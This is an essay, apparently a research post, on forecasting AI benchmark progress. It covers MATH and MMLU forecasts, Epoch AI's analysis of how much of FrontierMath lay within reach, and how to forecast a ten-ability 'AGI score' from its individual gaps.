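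The review's split is uncertain. It adds up to 18 points, while the score rose by 19.3. That difference is too small to matter, since Lightman and colleagues tested on only 500 problems, which gives a standard error of about 2 points. The bigger problem is that nobody ran the experiments that would separate the causes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not give the model's size, training data or amount of computation, so the 5 points for a larger model depend on an assumption about GPT-4's size. The 4 points for a better-trained base model repeat the 2022 estimate, so they can't confirm it.

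The 8 points for chain of thought are also hard to verify. Lightman and colleagues say they fine-tuned GPT-4 on its own solutions only to make it put each step on a new line. Steinhardt thought this had improved accuracy anyway, because a similar technique had raised another model's score from 74% to 82% on the easier word problems. But 8 is also what remains of his 18 points after subtracting the other estimates, so it may include causes he didn't consider.

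The papers show two such causes. OpenAI had mixed problems from MATH's training set into GPT-4's training data, which the rules permitted. The effect is hard to guess, because Lewkowycz and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH clearly improved PaLM but not Minerva, which had already been trained on so much mathematics. OpenAI also sampled 1,860 solutions per problem instead of 64. In Google's tests, voting over 64 samples reached 97% of the accuracy available from many more, so the extra samples probably added a point or two.

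The chain-of-thought entry shows why a forecaster should define "solved" in advance, since it was broad enough to cover almost any new way of getting a model to reason in steps. Steinhardt wrote in his review that he had mostly been thinking of better prompts, not of training a model on its own solutions. But his 2022 notes mention fine-tuning as one way to improve chain of thought, so he could fairly count the entry as a success.

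### A missed cause and a backward step

Steinhardt had estimated the benefit of a larger model while holding its training data constant. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and he added 2 points for this in his review. He had missed it because he imagined changes to Minerva one at a time, when the next record would come from a different model that changed many things together. Three of the table's entries, worth 11 of the 18 points, depended on OpenAI training and releasing GPT-4. The forecast also depended on someone fine-tuning that model for mathematics, which Steinhardt thought was far from certain even in hindsight.

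A new model can also be worse than its predecessor in some respects. Lightman and colleagues trained GPT-4 on two passes through a mathematical dataset of 1.5 billion tokens, or about 3 billion tokens at this stage, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. Steinhardt subtracted a point for this. That could be too much or too little, because OpenAI had filtered its dataset more strictly and GPT-4 may have been trained on a lot of mathematics earlier.

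Each stand-alone gain is estimated as if everything else stays the same. That suits forecasting the next version of one system, but the record can pass to another company's system, which includes only the earlier improvements that its developer knows about and chooses to use. This is a reason to allow some negative contributions or to reduce the total slightly.

### The improvement that worked but did not count

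Better selection produced almost exactly the gain Steinhardt had forecast. OpenAI paid people to label about 800,000 steps in GPT-4's solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. Lightman and colleagues then trained a second model to predict whether each step was correct, scored each solution by multiplying those probabilities, and kept the highest-scoring solution to each problem. This solved 78.2% of the problems, 8.6 points more than majority voting. Selecting with a model trained only on whether the final answers were right solved 72.4%.

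The question excluded any system trained on MATH's test set. OpenAI had added 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems to the step-checking model's training data and kept the other 500 for the evaluation. The highest eligible score was therefore the one from majority voting.

The improvement doesn't seem to have depended on those problems. Lightman and colleagues also tested the step-checking model on 234 questions from recent mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, too new to be in the training data. It got 72.9% right, compared with 61.3% for majority voting. A version trained without any test problems might well have set an eligible record, but OpenAI had no reason to design its experiment around a forecasting question.

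If 78.2% had counted, it would have fallen at roughly the 64th percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, so his forecast would have looked reasonable either way. He also settled ambiguous cases himself, which he admitted was awkward, though here the written rule was clear. A forecaster working from a list of bottlenecks has to include in each solve probability the chance that developers publish the improvement in a form the rules allow.

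A similar dispute arose a few weeks after the deadline, when GPT-4 scored 84.3% after researchers let it write and run code. Some readers of the review argued that this shouldn't count because contests forbid calculators, while others pointed out that the question didn't mention calculators.

### MMLU: an incomplete list and a better trend

The MMLU record in July 2022 was Chinchilla's 67.5%. Minerva was much stronger on the science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) subjects, with 75.0% against Chinchilla's 54.9%. These make up 19 of the 57 subjects, so a model with the strengths of both would gain

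(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points.

Steinhardt gave a 65% probability that someone would build one. He expected about 3 more points from further work on STEM questions. He also gave a 20% chance of a significant advance in retrieval, where a model looks up information while answering, but didn't estimate how many points it would add.

| Improvement | Gain in points | Solve probability | Contribution |
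| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla's and Minerva's strengths in one model | 6.7 | 0.65 | 4.4 |
| Further STEM improvements | 3 | already a median estimate | 3 |
| Retrieval | not given | 0.2 | unknown |

The probability-weighted sum is 67.5 + 4.4 + 3 = 74.9%. Even a 10-point gain from retrieval, weighted by its probability, would raise this only to 76.9%. Steinhardt's median forecast was 82%.

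He reached the higher figure in two ways. First, he treated the 6.7 points as already achieved, which raised the starting score to 74.2%, and guessed that all the other easy improvements would add 5 points, for a total of 79.2%. Second, he extrapolated from the rise in MMLU scores, which had been about 1.2 points a month. Three-quarters of that pace for a year would add 10.8 points to the 74.2%, giving 85%. He chose a median of 83% and lowered it to 82% for the chance that no major new model would appear.

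The extrapolation counted some progress twice, because it added a year of trend to a score that assumed Chinchilla and Minerva had been combined, and the past trend already included improvements of that kind. Starting from the actual record of 67.5% would have given 78.3%. The double counting brought the forecast closer to the actual result, which was higher than the forecast.

GPT-4 scored 86.4%, at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's distribution. The Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* resolved at the same figure. OpenAI used a prompt with five example questions, without retrieval, chain of thought or majority voting. The 6.7-point estimate had relied partly on majority voting. Without it, Minerva scored 63.9% on the STEM subjects, and the gain shrinks to 3 points.

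The strict sum was 11.5 points too low, so it missed about 60% of the rise. Another Google model, Flan-PaLM, reached 75.2% in October 2022, so the record had already passed 74.9% three months after the forecast. The main cause missing from the sum was the general improvement from training larger models on more data. Steinhardt had written that most of the progress would come from this, but he assigned it no points and included it in his forecast only through the trend.

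On MATH, the list alone implied about 69%, and the other evidence moved the forecast 4 points further from the result. On MMLU, the other evidence moved the forecast 7 points closer. Two questions are too few to establish how much weight to give each kind of evidence. But they show that a forecast based on an incomplete list can be far too low when broad improvements in new models matter more than fixes to particular weaknesses. The entry for unlisted causes may therefore need to be larger than all the named contributions together.

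### How other forecasters did

A year earlier, Steinhardt had commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasters expected the MATH record to be 12.7% in June 2022, and it was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Both results were outside their 90% intervals. As Ajeya points out, the MATH record came from Google's Minerva, which was published one day before the deadline, and the previous published record was about 7%. If Google had published two days later, the MATH forecast would have been slightly too high instead of 38 points too low. When one paper can raise the record by 43 points, the expected score on a given date depends heavily on when that paper appears.

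In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that Hypermind's forecasters expected a score as high as 52% on MATH by 2025. His forecasts were much better in 2022, when he wrote down his reasoning and probabilities. The median forecasts for June 2023 were as follows.

| Forecaster, July 2022 | MATH | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus crowd | 74% | close to 82% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
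| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Hypermind's forecast for MMLU was below the 74.2% one could already calculate from two existing models. Steinhardt had said in July that the forecast looked too low. On MATH, he judged that Hypermind had done better than he had, because its narrower distribution still included the result. He ranked the Metaculus crowd slightly ahead of himself overall. Since he had adjusted his MATH median toward the crowd's, their similar results are not independent evidence for his method.

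In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records on general forecasting questions) forecast scores for 2024 and 2030. In the opening round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH record was only 55%, because they had missed the Minerva result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in their final forecasts, the specialists assigned probabilities of 21.4% to the MATH outcome and 25% to the MMLU outcome, while the superforecasters assigned 9.3% and 7.2%.

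Knowledge of AI seems to have helped on these questions, but the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, which covered subjects from AI to carbon capture. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which favour such rules. Predicting no change would have worked poorly for MATH and MMLU, where the record scores each rose by about 19 points in a year.

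Later forecasts of AI benchmarks were more accurate. In the survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast was about right or fairly close on four of five benchmarks and 20 points too low on the fifth, Cybench.

### Where the two benchmarks stand now

The MATH record reached 94.8% by 1 January 2025, according to the resolution of Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd had expected 88% by mid-2025. Steinhardt's assumption that progress on MATH would slow also looks doubtful over the longer period. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fitted a straight line and two S-shaped curves to the record scores from 2020 to 2025. The straight line fitted MATH better than either S-shaped curve, though an S-shaped curve was slightly better for MMLU.

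Several leading models now score above 90% on MMLU and close to the maximum on MATH-500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues held back for their evaluation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on either test, and that developers increasingly favour harder ones. It adds that a company may also leave out a score because of cost or marketing, so a missing result doesn't prove that a benchmark is saturated.

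## How much of FrontierMath was within reach in October 2025

Steinhardt estimated what better selection could add to Minerva's MATH score by looking at how many problems it solved at least once in many attempts. In October 2025, Epoch AI applied the same idea to FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark. Its analysis divides the missing points between problems that models solve only sometimes (unreliability) and problems they never solve (inability).

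More than 60 mathematicians wrote new problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the original version, which had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the problems private, including 290 from Tiers 1–3, and bases its scores on the private ones. A model can run Python while it works and must submit a short program that returns its answer. A computer checks only the answer, so a model can pass without proving it.

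People score low on the benchmark under time pressure. systems-analysis.ru's *FrontierMath* describes a test in which eight teams of mathematics students and experts had 4.5 hours and internet access to solve 23 problems from Tiers 1–3. The average team solved about 19% of the problems, and about 35% were solved by at least one team.

### Solving a problem at least once

Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N tries. If the model has a probability p of solving a certain problem on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of solving it at least once is

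1 − (1 − p)^N.

Pass@32 counts a problem as solved if any of 32 tries succeeds, so it should include about 97% of the problems that the model solves on 10% of tries, 28% of those it solves on 1%, and 3% of those it solves on 0.1%.

A score from a single run doesn't show whether a model is unable to solve the problems it missed or just solves them inconsistently. A model that scores 29% might solve the same 29% of problems every time, in which case its pass@32 is also 29%. Or it might have a 29% chance of solving each problem, in which case its pass@32 is almost 100%.

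The measure works only if lucky guesses are rare. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing would get nearly every question right at least once in 32 tries. FrontierMath's answers are mostly large integers or complicated expressions, and its writers aimed to keep the chance of guessing one correctly below about 1%.

### What repeated runs added

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web.

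| Runs | GPT-5 | Gain from doubling, in points | ChatGPT Agent | Gain from doubling, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | – | 27% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | – | – |

On some other benchmarks, pass@N rises by a constant amount each time the number of runs doubles, so enough runs would solve everything if that continued indefinitely. On FrontierMath, each doubling added about one point less than the one before. If that pattern continued, GPT-5 would gain another half a point from 64 runs and then stop, while ChatGPT Agent would gain about 6 more points. For GPT-5 alone, 17 of the points between its typical score and 100% came from problems it solved in some of the 32 runs but not in a typical one, and 54 came from problems it never solved.

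As a check, Epoch AI picked ten problems that no run of any model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each. It solved none. That is some evidence against lucky guesses, since a 1% chance per try would have produced about ten correct answers. But the sample is small. Even if GPT-5 could have solved a quarter of the 125 problems that no model had solved, a random sample of ten would include none of those about 5% of the time. The check therefore does not rule out a score about 11 points higher.

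Repeated runs also cannot distinguish a tiny chance of success from none. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which GPT-5 gets right half the time. GPT-5 would need about 700 tries for an even chance of solving the problem once.

### Six groups of runs that mostly solved the same problems

Epoch AI then pooled these runs with all the others it had, 127 in total, and sorted them into six groups.

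| Group | Runs | Problems solved at least once | Problems no other group solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Agent | 16 | 49% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 46% | 1 |
| Various models on Epoch AI's benchmarking site | 52 | 37% | 7 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 33% | 1 |
| Miscellaneous experiments | 6 | 33% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 | 29% | 2 |

The six rates add up to 227%, but together the groups solved only 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Of those 165, 140 were solved by at least two groups, and on average about four groups solved each one. Although GPT-5 solved 134 problems, removing all 32 of its runs would lower the total by just one.

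ChatGPT Agent added the most, with 14 problems, or about 5 percentage points. Epoch AI attributes this to web search, which no other system in the pool had and which helps on problems that require adapting an obscure result. A forecaster could use 5 points as a rough estimate of the gain from search, but other differences between ChatGPT Agent and the rest of the pool might explain some of these solutions.

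The best single run had scored 29%. Measured against the whole pool, 28 of the missing points are due to unreliability and the other 43 to inability. The 28 points include problems that only a different model had solved, so making GPT-5 perfectly consistent wouldn't gain all of them. Gaining them all would require a developer to combine the strengths of several models in one, as with Chinchilla and Minerva on MMLU.

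### From 57% to a cap of 70%

Epoch AI estimated that the same models would eventually solve 70% of the problems if it kept running them. It started from the 57% already solved and added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It had no good way to extrapolate for the other models, so it assumed they had as much left to gain as ChatGPT Agent and added another 6 points.

This sum makes the unlikely assumptions that every additional problem would be new to the pool and that no two groups would add the same one. Other groups had already solved 23 problems that ChatGPT Agent hadn't, so all of the roughly 17 problems it was expected to add could be among those 23. The problems the other groups were expected to add could likewise all be in the pool already. If the estimates for each group are right, the total is between 57% and 70%, and the heavy overlap so far suggests it is closer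 to 57%.

The estimates for the groups are less certain than this range suggests. ChatGPT Agent's four gains also fit a rule in which each doubling of the number of runs adds about 83% as much as the one before. Under that rule, it has about 20 points left to gain instead of 6, although gaining 12 of them would take 512 runs. With 20 points for ChatGPT Agent and, by the same assumption, 20 for the other models, the sum is about 98%. Four data points aren't enough to choose between the two rules, so the 70% estimate depends heavily on Epoch AI's choice.

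The cap also applies only to models that existed in October 2025. A forecast for a later date needs another entry for what new models will be able to do.

### Errors in the problems

Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were flawed, and by October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2%. It allowed for 10%, which leads to the following division of the benchmark:

| Part of the benchmark | Points |
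| --- | --- |
| Best single run | 29 |
| Solved by at least one run in the pool | 28 |
| Possibly solvable with more runs | 13 |
| Flawed problems | 10 |
| Out of reach for current models | 20 |

The allowance for flaws was probably much too small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a new version, released on 12 June 2026, that corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed another 5, which together make up 43% of the set. If all these errors had prevented a correct answer from passing, the ceiling on the old version would have been 57%, and if half had, 79%. The 10% allowance was large enough only if fewer than a quarter of the errors had this effect.

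A second review of 35 problems, which systems-analysis.ru attributes to the benchmark's original technical report, had already found two wrong answers and six problems with missing assumptions. Wrong answers affected 6% of the sample, close to Epoch AI's first estimate, but the two kinds of error together affected 23%.

Errors like these can make a model look incapable of a problem it has solved. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the grading of one Tier 4 problem, which GPT-5 Pro and four configurations of GPT-5.2 had answered correctly. Some of the 43 points attributed to inability probably reflect similar errors. If so, correcting the benchmark would raise the score without any improvement in the models, and a forecaster should list benchmark errors as a separate bottleneck.

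### The scores in 2026

In a separate report on AI in 2030, Epoch AI had projected a score of 70% on Tiers 1–3 in the first half of 2026. In its October analysis, Epoch AI called this believable because models had already solved 57% of the problems at least once. But to reach 70%, a single model would have had to solve all of those reliably and gain another 13 percentage points from problems that no run had solved.

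Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored a record 50% on the old version in early 2026. That is 21 points above the best run of October 2025, but the score amounts to about 145 problems, which could all have been among the 165 already solved. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version when it came out in June.

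So the projection came true on the new version by a margin of 17 points. It is less clear whether it was right for the version that existed when Epoch AI made the projection, because the corrections raised scores across the board and GPT-5.4 Pro had been 20 points short on the old version.

The 87% also implies that Claude Fable 5 solved about 248 of the 285 private problems in the corrected set. Models had solved at most 165 of those by October 2025, so at least 83 had no earlier solution in the pool. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems, so those 83 could in principle all be ones that had been flawed. The totals for Tiers 1–3 therefore don't show how much of the gain came from greater ability.

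Epoch AI had proposed checking whether later gains came from problems already solved once, and its Tier 4 reports contain enough detail to do this. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private problems. The previous record was 9, and earlier models had together solved 13. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13, plus four that no model had solved before. The record therefore rose by six problems, two from solving more of the 13 and four from the newly solved problems.

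GPT-5.4 Pro then raised the record to 18, but only one of its solutions was new. For that one, the model seems to have used a shortcut from a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. Most of this smaller rise therefore came from better reliability, while most of the larger one came from new solutions.

By then, models had solved 20 of the 48 Tier 4 problems at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in September 2026, or 40 of its 41 private problems. At least 20 of those 40 had no recorded solution when GPT-5.4 Pro set its record in early 2026. Epoch AI had corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so at least eight of the previously unsolved problems were unchanged.

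OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, which might have helped its models. The Tier 4 results for GPT-5.4 Pro show no sign of this. The model solved 55% of the problems Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI and 25% of the rest, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

The October estimate was useful for judging how far reliability alone could raise the score, but it wasn't an upper limit for models released over the following year. A forecaster who had expected the 20 points "out of reach for current models" to stay out of reach would have been badly wrong within about eight months.

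### A survey that asked only for the score

In a survey that opened in late 2024, the AI Digest, which publishes explainers on AI, asked 421 people to forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, and they tended to expect fast progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The survey asked for a number and an optional range, with no list of causes, and few respondents explained their reasoning.

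Part of this accuracy came from errors that cancelled out. When the survey opened, the record was 2%. OpenAI then announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model. Epoch AI says that the median forecast made before this news was about 30% too low, and that the median made afterwards was about 10% too high. The later respondents had also seen a higher score for o3 than the survey's own measure would give. The 25% came from OpenAI's evaluation, but the survey used Epoch AI's evaluations for the final result, and o3's best score in those was about 18.7%.

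Respondents could also give an 80% range, and 76.5% of the valid ranges for FrontierMath included the result. That is close to the ideal of 80%, but it isn't strong evidence that the forecasters judged their uncertainty well. All of the ranges concern the same outcome, so a slightly different score at the end of 2025 could have fallen outside many of them.

One forecast that did split the benchmark was much less accurate. In May 2025, Epoch AI's reviewer of the survey expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and thinks even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast at the time. By the reviewer's account, about 25% of the problems were undergraduate level, 50% graduate level and 25% research level, so a model that could do most of the graduate problems would score close to 75%.

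The levels describe how hard the problems are for people, and they did not separate the problems that models could solve from those they couldn't. Models can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument. The author also thinks the forecast gave too much weight to o3's sudden jump.

Epoch AI instead used observed successes and failures in model runs to split the gap into unreliability and inability. By October, this split implied that a model could go from 29% to 40.7% without solving anything new, because that rise is less than half of the 28 points available from better reliability. Most of those runs took place after the survey opened, so its respondents couldn't have made the same calculation.

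## The "AGI score": ten equal parts and a 95% threshold

FrontierMath has one kind of task, so Epoch AI needed repeated runs to find out why models missed points. A score built from separate abilities shows directly which abilities are missing points. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a score for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The score covers ten broad abilities taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human intelligence based on statistical analyses of many cognitive tests.

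Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. (Fourati's figure of 58% for GPT-5 comes from an earlier version of the paper.) GPT-5's points were as follows.

| Ability | GPT-5 | Missing | Where GPT-5 lost points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 9 | 1 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 0 | – |
| Mathematics | 10 | 0 | – |
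| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 3 | Finding rules (2), adapting when rules change (1) |
| Working memory | 4 | 6 | Images and video (3), sound (2), links between the senses (1) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 10 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 6 | Made-up facts (4), fluency (2) |
| Visual processing | 4 | 6 | Perception (2), reasoning (2), generation (1), scanning (1) |
| Auditory processing | 6 | 4 | Speech sounds, voice, rhythm and music (1 each) |
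| Speed | 3 | 7 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 57 | 43 | |

The total rose by 30 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, in about two and a half years. The whole rise came from seven of the ten abilities, which have only 20 points left to gain. GPT-5 scored the same as GPT-4 on the other three (memory storage, memory retrieval and speed), and unless those improve, the total cannot rise above 77%. Extending the total at its past pace ignores this limit and gives a score above 95% in the second half of 2028.

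Many of the points are all or nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues award the four points for avoiding hallucinations (false information given as fact) only if a model hallucinates on less than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a factual quiz, without using the internet. A model that cut its rate from 30% to 6% would gain none of these points. The two points for visual reasoning require more than 80% on each of five benchmarks. If a future model had a 90% chance of passing each one, independently, its chance of getting the two points would be only 59%. A forecaster therefore has to estimate the chance of crossing each threshold, not just the average improvement.

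### Ordinary engineering for most gaps, a breakthrough for memory

Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, examined the gaps one by one with Hiscott. They expect ordinary engineering to close every gap they discuss except long-term memory storage, but their evidence is better for some gaps than for others.

The forecast is strongest where two models can be compared. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for the layout of a place, the same models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. If scores on each test kept rising at the same rate, models would reach the definition's 80% threshold on SPACE about five months after GPT-5. They would take nearly two years to reach 90% on MindCube, the threshold the definition sets for a version of that test.

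For hallucinations and audio, Khoja and Hiscott point to companies that were already doing better than OpenAI. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of SimpleQA questions. Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated much less often, though still more often than people. In audio, the startup Sesame AI had better voice models than the leading laboratories. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the large companies could fix audio if they gave it higher priority.

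Khoja and Hiscott argue by analogy that models should come to match people's working memory for images and sound, since they already do for text. GPT-5 is faster than people at reading, writing and arithmetic but slower at some tasks with images, sound or a computer mouse. They expect the usual yearly gains in speed to close that gap. They attribute most of the lost reasoning points to perception, because leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when given the puzzles as text.

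The evidence is weakest for world modeling, an intuitive grasp of how physical objects behave. In IntPhys 2, a model must classify the events in a video as physically possible or impossible. The best models did only slightly better than chance, and the definition requires 85%. Khoja and Hiscott mention that researchers such as Yann LeCun think this may take more fundamental advances, but reply that general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. They give no trend for world modeling. A model that failed here would lose only the last two perception points, which require passing all five perception tasks.

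Memory storage means learning from new experience and retaining it. Current models can't do this because their weights, the numbers that store what they learned in training, stay fixed after release. Khoja and Hiscott think a "standard breakthrough" would be enough, comparable to the first reasoning models in 2024. It might let a model update its weights as it works. Their evidence is mostly that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken about the problem, and that Anthropic's has described possible solutions. This suggests the companies are working on it, but doesn't help much in estimating when they will succeed.

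### What the forecast implies about memory

Khoja forecasts a 50% chance of a score above 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The forecast doesn't include a probability for any single bottleneck, but the scoring rules limit what those probabilities can be.

Scores come in whole points, so "above 95%" means at least 96, and GPT-5's successors have to gain at least 39 of the 43 points that GPT-5 missed. If memory storage stays at zero, the maximum score is 90, so even a system that is perfect at everything else needs six of the ten memory points. The chance of passing the threshold therefore can't exceed the chance of gaining those six points, which Khoja has to believe is at least 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

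The chances have to be higher, since the other gaps might also stay open. Suppose there is an 80% chance that everything except memory will be good enough by the end of 2028, independently of progress on memory. The chance of solving memory must then be 62.5% to give Khoja's 50%. For 2030, memory and everything else would each need about a 90% chance.

The threshold is Khoja's choice, because the definition itself requires 100%. A system could score 96% and still fail the hallucination test.

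### An illustrative forecast for the end of 2028

The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the calculation works. For simplicity, each gap either closes completely or stays as it was with GPT-5.

| Gap | Gain in points | Solve probability | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term memory storage | 10 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Speed | 7 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Working memory | 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
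| Visual processing | 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Auditory processing | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| General knowledge | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 43 | | 33.2 |

The expected score is 57 + 33.2 = 90.2. To pass 95, a system has to close all five larger gaps, because each is worth more than four points. If the gaps close independently, the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 24.6%. The three smaller gaps prevent success only if the auditory gap and at least one of the other two both stay open, which has a probability of 1.9%. The chance of passing 95 is therefore about 24%.

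If progress is as strongly correlated as these probabilities allow, then whenever developers solve memory storage, they have also closed every other gap. The chance of passing 95 is then 60%, and the expected score is still 90.2.

Khoja's 50% is between these two figures. A forecaster could reach it by using the probabilities in the table and assuming the gaps are fairly strongly correlated, or by treating the gaps as independent and giving each of the five larger ones about an 87% chance of being closed. The published forecast is compatible with both, though they are quite different views of AI progress.

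### Causes that cross the ten abilities

The scoring treats the ten abilities separately, so adding their points counts nothing twice. But one weakness can lower the scores for several abilities. Weak handling of images probably affects 11 of the missing points: five in visual processing, four in working memory and two in reasoning. It may also explain some of the seven points missing for speed, since Hendrycks and colleagues note that several speed tests involve images or sound, which GPT-5 handles slowly. A forecaster who listed "visual perception" as a bottleneck and gave it only the six points missing from visual processing would underestimate it.

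Keeping the ten abilities as the list avoids this problem for the expected score, but the shared cause still affects the chance of passing the threshold. In the example, suppose one advance has a probability of 0.8 and would close the gaps in speed, working memory and visual processing together. The expected score doesn't change, but the chance of passing 95 rises from 24% to 38%.

The same weakness can also be fixed in more than one way. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a weakness. The main example is a long context window, which lets a model take in a lot of text at once. A programmer can give the model an entire codebase each time instead of relying on it to remember the code. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this is expensive and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

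The tests are designed to exclude this workaround. The examiner has to start a new session and turn off external tools, and in many of the sample tasks the system must recall something it encountered 48 hours' worth of experience earlier, such as a story, a phone number or a named procedure. A longer context window should therefore earn no storage points, even if it is useful in practice.

It is less clear how graders would score a system that writes notes to itself and reads them in the next session. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 in an agentic harness to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory. If graders treated the notes as part of the system, several of the ten memory points might require only ordinary engineering. If they treated the notes as an external tool, the points would probably require the breakthrough that Khoja and Hiscott describe. A forecaster has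 to settle this before estimating a solve probability, because a system can't reach 95% without some of the memory points.

### Equal weights and the weakest link

Hendrycks and colleagues gave every ability the same weight because they don't know which ones matter most in AI. In people, scores on reasoning tests predict scores on other cognitive tests, but that may not hold for AI. They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

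Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weights are themselves a strong claim. For example, a slow system can still learn over time, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Reynolds suggests basing the weights partly on how closely each ability relates to general intelligence in people, and offers an illustrative set: 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed.

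With these weights, GPT-5 would score about 64%. Memory storage would count for less, despite Reynolds's argument for its importance, so a system without it could reach 93%. To pass 95%, the system would need just under a third of the memory component instead of more than half. The choice of weights can therefore change the threshold forecast considerably, even if everyone agrees about the future of the technology.

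A different objection is that the abilities shouldn't be added at all. Khoja and Hiscott write that a complete system is "arguably only as strong as its weakest link". Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine limited by its worst part, and warn that a system that scored 90% overall but had no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

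Fourati responds to this objection by combining the ordinary mean and the stricter ones described earlier into one measure. GPT-5 scores 24% on it and GPT-4 scores 7%. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on memory storage would score about 38%. Fourati simulated raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0 to 30% of full marks. This adds 3 points to the ordinary average but, by the same formula, raises the combined measure from 24% to about 55%. A forecaster using this measure would have to focus almost entirely on predicting when memory storage will first work at all.

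Fourati argues that the combined measure is more realistic because GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. But the Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists an ARC-AGI-2 score of 85% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A model without memory storage can't score more than about 38% on Fourati's measure, so either GPT-5.5 had gained some memory or its two scores differed widely.

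### Criticism of the definition

*A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the ban on external tools in the memory tests because the examiners allowed chain of thought, which also uses a strength (writing) to make up for a weakness (logic). Hendrycks and colleagues might answer that the workarounds they call contortions are inefficient and break down on long tasks. The post already argues that cost can't be the criterion, since training a model is also a very expensive workaround. It also argues that the tests assume a mind is a single unit like a human one, so a system made of several cooperating parts could be generally intelligent and still fail.

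This criticism seems right about the boundary between a system and its tools, which the definition leaves partly to the grader. Forecasters can still predict the score, but they have to specify which parts of a system count.

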